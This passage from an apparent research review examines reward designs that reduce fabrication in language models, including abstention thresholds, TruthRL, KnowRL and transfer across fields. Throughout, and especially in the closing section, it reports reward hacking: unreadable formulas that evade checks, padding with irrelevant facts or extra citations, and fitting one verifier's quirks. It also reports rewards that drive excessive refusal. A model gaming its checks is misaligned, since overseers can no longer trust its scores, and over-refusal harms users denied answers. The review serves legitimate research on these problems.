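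The database check would need fixing before anyone used it as a reward. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave wrong formulas half the time, and the check caught almost none of them because the model wrote the numbers as subscripts, which the program couldn't read. If training didn't penalize unreadable formulas, a model could learn to write all its doubtful formulas in a form the check couldn't read.

The other weakness is that the check can reject correct answers. The database held calculated values for the band gap, a property that determines how well a material conducts electricity. Calculated values are typically lower than measured ones, which the models usually gave. Of 116 answers that the check marked as wrong, 107 were correct, and training on those results would have taught the models to replace measurements with less accurate calculations.

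## Rewards that make abstaining worthwhile

If a model never learned a compound's formula or a case's page number and has no search tool, a reward can at best teach it to abstain, by declining to answer or leaving the item out. Abstaining lowers the fabrication rate, but so does recalling more items correctly, so a lower rate alone doesn't show which of the two caused it.

Suppose a model gives 800 references in answer to 100 questions, and 400 are fabricated. After training, it might still give 800 references, with 200 fabricated, or it might give only 400, with 100 fabricated. The fabrication rate falls from 50% to 25% either way, but the number of real references rises from 400 to 600 in the first case and drops to 300 in the second. A study therefore has to report the numbers of real items, fabricated items and abstentions before and after training. For questions with one short answer,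 these are the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

### When answering pays

Suppose a correct item earns 1 point, a fabricated one costs c points and abstaining earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × c

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns 0, the expected reward for answering is above zero exactly when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than c/(1 + c). The threshold is 1/2 for c = 1 and 2/3 for c = 2. Kalai and colleagues do the same calculation in reverse, choosing the threshold first and deriving the deduction from it.

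If abstaining scores s points instead of 0, the threshold becomes (c + s)/(1 + c). In Goyal's reward for medical references, c is about 2 and citing nothing scores −1, which lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/3.

Verifier errors also move the threshold. If the verifier rejects a share e of correct items, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when p is greater than c/((1 + c)(1 − e)). With c = 2 and a database that lacks 10% of real cases, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.74. With c = 1 and a verifier that rejects half of correct answers, the threshold reaches 1, so answering never has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

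Under GRPO, abstaining becomes more likely whenever its reward is above the group average. For example, if eight answers to one question include two correct (+1), four wrong (−1) and two abstentions (0), the mean reward is −0.25, and the advantages are about +1.51 for the correct answers, +0.30 for the abstentions and −0.90 for the wrong ones. If four answers were correct and two wrong, the abstentions would get −0.30 instead. Over many questions, the model can learn to abstain selectively, but only if its internal activations distinguish the questions it usually gets right from the rest. Otherwise it can only learn to abstain more or less often on all questions.

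### Two values or three

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed conference paper, compares two rewards for factual questions. Both give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but the two-valued reward also gives −1 for an abstention, while the three-valued reward gives 0. In the group above with two correct answers, the two-valued reward would give abstentions and wrong answers the same advantage, −0.58. In a group with no correct answers, the model would learn nothing from the two-valued reward, while the three-valued reward would still favour abstaining.

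They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets: NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The models answered either from memory or with retrieved documents, and a judging model graded the answers. These are Llama's averages over the four tests, with abstentions calculated as the remainder:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
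|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| From memory, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| From memory, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With documents, original model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents, two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents, three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When the model answered from memory, the three-valued reward replaced wrong answers with abstentions but did not increase the number of correct answers. With documents, it also increased the number of correct answers. The two-valued reward gave more correct answers in both settings, but it eliminated abstention and, when the model answered from memory, increased the number of wrong answers.

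The abstentions seem well placed. When the models had documents, the three-valued reward produced 7.8 points fewer correct answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones than the two-valued reward. If the difference consists of questions on which the two-valued model guessed and the three-valued model abstained, about 21% of the guesses were right, well below the threshold of 1/2. The three-valued reward also worked better than teaching abstention by imitation. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, relabelled the question "I don't know" if none was right, then applied SFT. Answering from memory, the resulting Llama model gave fewer correct answers (19.9%) and more wrong ones (33.5%) than the model trained with the three-valued reward.

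They also varied the reward for abstaining, which changes the threshold. For Llama on CRAG with documents, the results moved in the expected direction:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/4 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1/2 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 3/4 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but their main score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which gives errors the same weight as that reward does. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a correct one did good, the scores would be −23.0, −1.6 and +3.1, and the reward of +0.5 would score highest.

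The verifier mattered more than these settings. When a simple rule replaced the judging model during training, the share of wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but the published scores imply that the trained model gave almost no correct answers and abstained about 96% of the time. The rule probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, which would have pushed the threshold towards 1. A citation verifier that rejects many valid citations could have the same effect.

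### Training on questions without an answer

Ordinary reinforcement learning can remove a model's tendency to abstain. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this with unsolvable mathematics problems. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to alter competition problems, for example by deleting a necessary fact. One problem about a run of consecutive whole numbers originally said that the run starts at 1, and the altered version leaves this out. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

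The researchers trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using proximal policy optimization instead of GRPO. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On UMWP, a separate set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other models' refusal rates also fell.

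The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the reward. Refusal rates after each kind of training were as follows (SelfAware consists of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located):

| Model | UMWP, ordinary | UMWP, with 10% | SelfAware, ordinary | SelfAware, with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
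| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The three larger models now refused far more often than before any training, even on factual questions, which the training did not include. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Average accuracy on five sets of solvable problems fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points.

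This loss of accuracy follows from the reward. Suppose the model cannot tell whether a problem has a solution, and a share q of the training problems have none. Refusing earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q) × p, where p is the chance of solving a solvable problem. Refusing therefore earns more when p is below q/(1 − q), which is 0.11 when q is 10% and 1 when q is 50%. Consistent with this, Llama's accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 36% with no unanswerable problems in the training data to 25% when they made up half of it. The training also sometimes rewarded refusing a solvable problem, because some of the supposedly unanswerable problems had solutions. In a manual check, Shi and colleagues judged 86.9% of o3-mini's alterations correct.

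The method is less suited to a real case that the model can't recall. When a question has an answer, this reward gives 0 for both a refusal and a wrong answer, so it doesn't encourage the model to admit ignorance. The method is closer to the situation where no suitable source exists, much like the missing passages that Franzone and colleagues used for their legal reward models. Shi and colleagues also do not report how often the trained models refused solvable problems, so it is unclear whether the lost accuracy comes from refusals or errors.

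Refusals can also depend on whether the prompt includes a refusal instruction. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) included one in half of their training prompts and removed it from all the test prompts. The model then refused none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation.

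With the instruction in place, even a small reward for refusing reduced wrong answers. Wang and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than refusing only when the model has more than a 10% chance of being right. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and its correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. Because the model was right less than 3% of the time, it was well below the 10% threshold on most questions, and nearly all of the improvement came from refusals.

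### Long answers

A long legal or medical answer may contain dozens of claims. An obvious reward is the share that are true, but this favours saying less. If an answer contains four claims that are certainly true, adding a fifth with an 80% chance of being true lowers the expected share from 100% to 96%. The safest answer is the single claim to which the model assigns the highest probability. If each true claim instead added 1 point and each false one subtracted 2, the fifth claim would add 0.4 points on average. But the model could then raise its score by padding its answer with easy, true claims.

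Wang and colleagues used a stricter reward for long answers, giving 1 point if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing, an answer with five claims passes 59% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 12% of the time. To discourage thin answers, they subtracted up to 0.2 points for giving no more than the necessary information. Even after the full deduction, the five-claim answer would earn 0.39 points on average, compared with 0.12 for the 20-claim answer.

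The trained models said less. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs, Qwen3-4B's answers went from 22.6 claims to 14.7, while the share of true claims rose from 89.9% to 97.3%. Each answer contained about 14.3 true claims instead of 20.3, and 0.4 false ones instead of 2.3. The number of true claims rose in only one of six comparisons (two models on three tests), from about 4.8 to 6.1 for Qwen3-4B on FactScore, a test that asks for biographies. The same model's share of fully correct biographies appears to have risen from 5.0% to 44.2%, but a refusal counted as correct, and the trained model refused about 30% of the time.

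Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to prevent thin answers. Rewarding answers that a judge considered more informative than the original model's did not restore the missing claims, possibly because the judge rated the shorter, more accurate answers higher. Rewarding the number of claims relative to the original answer made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

#### Adding detail and relevance to the reward

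Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combined three terms:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that a program could support through web searches. W is 1 if a judging model rates the answer above one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight detail and relevance. The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero and also lowers the score of very short answers. An answer with one claim, if supported, scores 1/2 on this term, while an answer with 50 supported claims and no others scores 50/51.

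The judge is there because a model can also raise its score with true statements that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model identified him as an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of this reward, using a variant of GRPO after an initial round of SFT. These are averages over six tests:

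| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| First term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| With detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| With relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| With relevance and detail (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
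| With relevance and detail (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Even when the reward counted only the share of supported claims, the model added true but less relevant statements instead of saying less, and the term for detail made this worse. Including the judge's preference in the reward corrected this with little loss of accuracy. The main published model was therefore trained without the detail term (λ = 0). Its answers contain more supported claims than the original model's and about half as many unsupported ones, so the improvement doesn't come merely from abstaining.

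The evidence comes from one small model, and nobody checked the claims by hand. But Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models to judge the answers in training and in the final test, so the trained model is less likely to have learned only the quirks of one judge.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training, which makes it possible to measure an answer's omissions as well as its errors. It also penalizes excessive length to discourage padding.

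#### Checking the reasoning and rewarding refusals

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 points for a correct final answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, and adds or subtracts 1 for format. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has a higher expected score than refusing when 2p − (1 − p) > 1, or p > 2/3. GPT-4o-mini also splits the model's reasoning into separate facts and compares them with a knowledge base. The share of supported facts, from 0 to 1, is added to the reward.

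Reasoning that states no facts gets 0 for this share, so the model can't earn credit with an empty chain of thought. But a single safe fact earns the full point, as much as 20 supported ones. This term can also lower the threshold for answering. If 60% of the facts pass when the model answers, and it states none when it refuses, answering has the higher expected reward once the probability of being correct exceeds about 0.47.

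After training, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 gave wrong answers to 57.7% of 300 SimpleQA questions, down from 78.0%, and refused to answer 40.7%, up from 20.3%. The number of correct answers stayed at five. In a repeat with five sampled answers per question, wrong answers fell by 14.2 percentage points instead of 20.3. The trained model still answered about 59% of the questions and got 97% of those answers wrong, so it was far from following the threshold in its reward.

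Most of the change came from the points for refusing. Removing the fact check raised wrong answers by only three points, to 60.7%. When refusals lost 1 point, the same as errors, wrong answers were at 78.7%, about where they had started. Refusals rose early in that run, then fell as the model learned to guess, which could only help its score. On a Chinese version of the test, adding the fact check increased wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3% and reduced refusals, as expected from a lower threshold for answering, though Ren and colleagues ran each version only once. They also trained the model with TruthRL's simpler reward, which lowered wrong answers on SimpleQA almost as much, to 61.0%.

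### What an abstention costs a lawyer or clinician

These experiments give an abstention a fixed number of points and do not measure what the person who asked loses by not getting an answer. The threshold formula gives a rough idea of how much that could matter. Suppose a real citation saves a lawyer 30 minutes of research, and finding out that one is false takes 15 minutes. Then c is 0.5, and a citation is worth having if its chance of being real exceeds 1/3. A lawyer who files without checking can lose far more. At $300 an hour, the 30 minutes are worth $150. If one false citation were certain to bring a penalty like Feldman's, nearly $39,000, c would be about 259 and the threshold 99.6%.

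An abstention may do harm when a clinician has no time to look anything up. Suppose its penalty is half the size of the reward for a correct answer, so s = −0.5. This lowers the threshold for answering most when the penalty for a wrong answer is small. If that penalty is the same size as the reward for a correct answer, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If it is 20 times as large, as it might be for a wrong dose, the threshold falls only from 0.95 to 0.93.

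The average number of correct answers may also understate what a user loses when a model abstains. A model trained to abstain will probably do so most often on obscure sources, where an experienced lawyer needs more help than with famous cases. The wording of an abstention also matters, because a lawyer who reads that no case supports an argument may drop it when the model merely failed to recall one.

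How much harm a wrong answer does compared with abstaining differs between users and tasks, so no single confidence threshold set during training will suit everyone. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* proposes a reward that trains the model to state its probability of being correct and to abstain when that probability falls below a threshold the user has chosen. A lawyer could then choose a low threshold when looking for leads and a high one when preparing a brief.

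## Whether the gains carry over to other questions and fields

A developer who has trained a model to cite real papers on covid-19 would also like it to cite real papers on other diseases, and perhaps real court cases. The farther the new questions are from the training questions, the less certain it is that the training helps. There are five kinds of transfer:

| Kind of transfer | Example, after training on citations about covid-19 |
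|---|---|
| New questions from the same collection | Covid-19 questions left out of training |
| A new collection in the same field | Questions on bowel disease from another source |
| A new field | Citations to court cases |
| A new kind of item | Names and structures of compounds |
| Unrelated skills kept intact | Mathematics and programming no worse than before |

Most of the experiments so far tested models on new questions from the same collection they were trained on. This was true of the Chinese models that cited more statutes correctly, the models that gave better-supported diagnoses, ether0 and Chem-R-Faithful. A model can't pass these tests just by memorizing answers, but it could pass them with habits that only work for that collection. For medical references, only Goyal tested a model on a new collection, and training on COVID-QA reduced fabrication on MedAESQA by at most 8.8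 percentage points.

### From commercial law to tax law

The Thai experiment offers a harder test within one field. After training their models on commercial law, Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested them on NitiBench-Tax, a set of real rulings that the Thai Revenue Department has published since 2021. A tax question has 2.62 correct sections on average, while a question in the commercial-law test has one. The reference answers are about eight times as long. The search program also misses more of the relevant sections, which lowers the highest possible F1 score from 0.922 to 0.481. These are the F1 scores for citations on the tax questions:

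| Model | Original | After SFT | After GRPO, similarity reward | After GRPO, judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.211 | 0.098 | 0.156 | 0.168 |
| Typhoon2 | 0.127 | 0.107 | 0.211 | 0.204 |
| OpenThaiGPT1.5 | 0.185 | 0.104 | 0.248 | 0.209 |

SFT improved all three models on commercial law but made all three worse on tax law. GRPO did better than SFT in every comparison, but it improved on the original model only for Typhoon2 and OpenThaiGPT1.5, the two with extra training on Thai text. GPT-4o scored 0.438 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.457, far above any of the fine-tuned models.

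Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest that GRPO makes a model more likely to give correct answers it already gives occasionally, rather than extending what it can do. On this account, the two Thai models had more correct answers to draw on. The researchers suspect that SFT disrupted existing abilities or fitted the training data too closely. Their explanation for GRPO is plausible but incomplete, because plain Qwen2.5 had the highest tax score of the three before training, and even the best of the trained models scored only slightly higher than that.

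The number of correct sections may also have mattered. Tax questions have about 2.6 correct sections on average. If training on commercial law taught the models to cite only one section, a correct citation on a tax question would earn an F1 score of about 0.55. This is a guess, because the study does not report how many sections the models cited.

The gains from rewarding citations alone did not carry over to tax questions. Without the reward for the answer's text, OpenThaiGPT1.5's tax score fell to 0.166, below the original model's, even though its commercial law score had risen by more than half. The similarity reward produced the highest tax score but reduced coverage of the reference answers from 0.337 to 0.250. On tax questions, an answer's similarity to the reference answer had almost no relation to whether it covered the right points.

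The differences between individual models are uncertain because each score comes from one training run and the published scores are consistent with a test of only 50 cases. The advantage of GRPO over SFT is more reliable because it appeared in all six comparisons. As with commercial law, the F1 scores do not show whether fabrication rose or fell.

### A reward for answers without contradictions

A reward that covers many subjects should depend less on the habits of one collection. In a preprint, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO and a reward that can only be 1 or 0. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's models. The method has four steps:

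1. GPT-4.1 selects prompts whose original responses contain facts that someone could check.
2. A program searches the web with the original response and saves up to ten pages. It drops prompts with fewer than three.
3. For each answer the model writes in training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
4. Another model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with these passages. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise.

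An admission of ignorance contradicts nothing, so it always earns a reward of 1. The reward alone would therefore favour never answering. The KL penalty prevents this, but in one comparison with a weak penalty (β = 0.001), the model wrote short, uninformative answers, and tripling β corrected the problem.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested the models on questions from other collections and on ten tests of general skills. They compared the binary reward with VeriScore, a graded reward based on the share of an answer's claims that the passages support. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

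| Test | Original | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, wrong claims | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| WildHallucinations, wrong claims | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| PopQA, wrong answers | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| GPQA, wrong answers | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval, quality of open-ended answers | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of the ten skill tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

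WildHallucinations covers people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. PopQA consists of short factual questions, and GPQA of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The smaller model's share of wrong claims in the biographies fell by a similar amount, from 81.9% to 46.5%, while its average on the skill tests fell from 58.7 to 58.2.

The binary reward made the larger model more selective, with little change in how much it knew. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). On PopQA, it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions, yet correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required a guess, 20.6% of answers were correct, compared with 20.2% before training.

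The graded reward encouraged vague statements and irrelevant facts, which are easy to support. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried converting VeriScore to 1 or 0 at a cut-off of 0.5, and having the checker rate the whole answer from 0 to 10. Both variants lowered the quality of open-ended answers. So the benefit seems to require both a check of the whole answer and a score without partial credit.

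The evidence that the models kept their other skills is weaker than it looks from the averages. The researchers stopped training whenever a model lost more than 10% on any skill test, so they partly selected for models without large losses. Yet the published graded-reward model lost 23% on AlpacaEval, which suggests that they did not apply the rule uniformly. They also trained the graded-reward model for about half as many steps as the binary-reward model.

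In this experiment, the gains carried over to new collections and the model kept its unrelated skills. The experiment didn't test whether the gains carry over to a new field, because WildChat covers many subjects and the researchers held none of them out. The checker can also miss invented citations, because its instructions allow statements that the passages neither support nor contradict. Web pages seldom state that a case does not exist, so an answer could cite an invented case and still earn the full reward.

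### Training in one field and testing in another

No published experiment appears to have rewarded a model for real citations in law and then tested it in medicine, or the reverse. None appears to have trained a model on citations and tested it on chemical compounds either. Several studies cover two fields but train a separate model for each. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), for example, describes a training method for medical models and a "cross-domain validation" in law, but the researchers trained a new model on 10,000 legal questions for the legal test. This shows that the method works in both fields, but not that a medical model became better at law.

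The same is true of *EvidenceRL*, in which Tamo and colleagues used different support checkers for the medical and legal models. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai only hypothesize that the problem they found extends beyond medicine, but they still found substantial gains when they used a general-purpose NLI model instead of a medical one. A developer in another field could therefore probably reuse their reward, but would still have to train a model with it.

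The closest test of a new field used supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, had models write biographies, plots of books and films, and explanations of medical terms. A simple classifier read each model's internal activations and removed the claims it judged false. The researchers then trained the model on what was left of its own text. They trained on one subject at a time and tested on all three. For Mistral-7B, these are the shares of claims that a reference document supported:

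| Tested on | Original | Trained on biographies | Trained on plots | Trained on medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 29.6% | 76.6% | 68.6% | 56.8% |
| Plots | 13.6% | 59.7% | 70.9% | 54.1% |
| Medical terms | 34.6% | 53.6% | 52.0% | 68.8% |

Every model improved on subjects it had not trained on, though training on the tested subject always worked better. The gains were less consistent for Llama-2-7B, whose score on plots fell from 47.4% to 46.4% after training on medical terms.

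Much of the improvement came from making fewer claims. After training on biographies, Mistral made 23.9 claims about each medical term instead of 66.4, and the number of supported claims fell from roughly 23 to 13. Shorter answers alone can raise the supported share. When Newman and colleagues trained Mistral on medical terms after removing claims at random, the share rose from 34.6% to 41.1%. They did not run this control for training on one subject and testing on another. The program that checked the test answers also supplied the classifier's training labels, so the gains may partly reflect that program's biases.

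#### Gains in accuracy

Results on accuracy are less encouraging. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they were based on. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other fields. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge questions, with 40,000 problems each. None improved significantly outside its own field, and the mathematics and programming versions got significantly worse there.

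They also report that Fino1-8B, a model trained on finance, lost accuracy in medicine and law. Its score on PubMedQA, a medical test, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%, but guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%. The scoring program probably could not read most of the answers, so these scores are a poor measure of medical knowledge. Training Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics even raised its accuracy in other fields by 1.4 points.

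None of this measures fabrication. After medical training, a model could answer no more legal questions correctly than before and still invent fewer cases, if it had learned to leave out cases it had low confidence in.

### What could transfer and what could not

Training on references can change how cautious a model is, which sources it tends to cite and how it formats them. Caution is the most likely of these to carry over, because a model may have similar internal signs of uncertainty about different subjects. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a finding that models asked repeatedly who wrote a paper gave accurate author lists for real papers but inconsistent ones for invented papers. A reward could teach a model to omit references that show this sign of uncertainty, whatever the subject.

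Experiments on abstention partly support this idea. Training on unanswerable mathematics problems also restored refusals on factual questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose abstention also improved on questions about little-known facts, and the researchers suggest that its policy transfers beyond the fields it trained on. Medicine remained difficult, however. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), supervised training on questions about time made models somewhat more likely to abstain correctly on other subjects, but the researchers conclude that the ability is hard to generalize.

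Even if a model's estimates of its uncertainty transfer to new questions, the point at which it should abstain may not. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a selector that estimates the chance that an answer is right and decides whether to show it. With estimates calibrated on another dataset, the selector was better at ranking answers to NaturalQuestions by confidence, but its overall score was negative because the penalties for wrong answers exceeded the credit for correct ones. In law and medicine, a model trained on famous papers might answer too readily when asked for obscure cases.

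A signal that works for facts may fail for citations, as Naboulsi found with a classifier trained on general true and false statements. This is evidence against a single internal signal for all false statements, although it comes from only one classifier on one model. Caution about citations may therefore not extend to chemical names.

A preference for well-known sources could also transfer. Goyal's model cited the *New England Journal of Medicine* more often after training, and a model with the same preference might choose more famous court decisions. It would then invent fewer cases but cite more that do not fit the argument. Nobody has tested this, and the model may have learned only to favour certain medical journals. Its habit of leaving out DOIs would not make case citations more accurate, because they do not have DOIs.

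Memory of particular items cannot transfer, because recalling more real papers on bowel disease doesn't help a model recall the page number of a court decision or the structure of a cancer drug. The PopQA results with required guesses fit this, since the model made far fewer errors without knowing more answers. Fabrication also varies by field, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* links this to each model's initial training data.

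### Whether the model has learned one verifier's habits

All of these gains could be smaller than they look if training taught the model which answers a particular verifier accepts. Suppose 85 of 100 references are fabricated both before and after training, but the model shifts towards near copies of real titles. If the verifier then wrongly accepts 10% of the fabricated references instead of 2%, the measured fabrication rate would fall from 83.3% to 76.5% with no change in the true rate. The rate Goyal measured fell by a similar amount, from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the test of that verifier was too small to rule this out.

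A second, independent verifier can detect this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models trained to satisfy lists of criteria, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. A panel of other models judged the same answers. The researchers define the exploitation rate as the share of newly credited criteria that the panel unanimously rejected.

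With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward rose sharply in both fields tested, one of them medicine, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, which neither the training verifier nor the panel had influenced, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a decline that the training reward did not reveal. The medical model trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316.

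Panels can also be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using a task for which a program can compute the exact reward. Models with 4 billion parameters had to explain the decisions of software policies, such as access rules, and cite the grounds for them. The researchers trained models with deliberately flawed verifiers. One verifier, a rough test of whether the citations were sufficient, led the model to pad its answers with extra citations. This lowered the exact reward in every repetition, significantly in most. Another lenient verifier lowered it even more. The citations refer to grounds for a decision instead of published sources, but the exploit resembles the repeated statutes in the Chinese experiment.

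Studies of fabrication seldom test a model with a different checker from the one used in training. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DPO reduced hallucinations by 55.9%, but the researchers measured this with their own detector, in what they call a closed loop. Chem-R-Faithful and Goyal's model were also trained and tested with the same verifier. When Tamo and colleagues rescored their medical models with a second NLI model, the gains remained, but most were smaller.

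*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* comes closer to an independent test. Qwen3-32B checked answers during training, while GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim in the biographies in the final test, using different documents. On GPQA, a program compared the chosen option with the correct one, so the fall in wrong answers from 50.0% to 28.3% cannot come from habits that fool a language model acting as judge. An equivalent test for citations would train a model against CourtListener and look up its cases in Westlaw, or train it against CrossRef and have librarians search for the papers. No published study appears to have done either.
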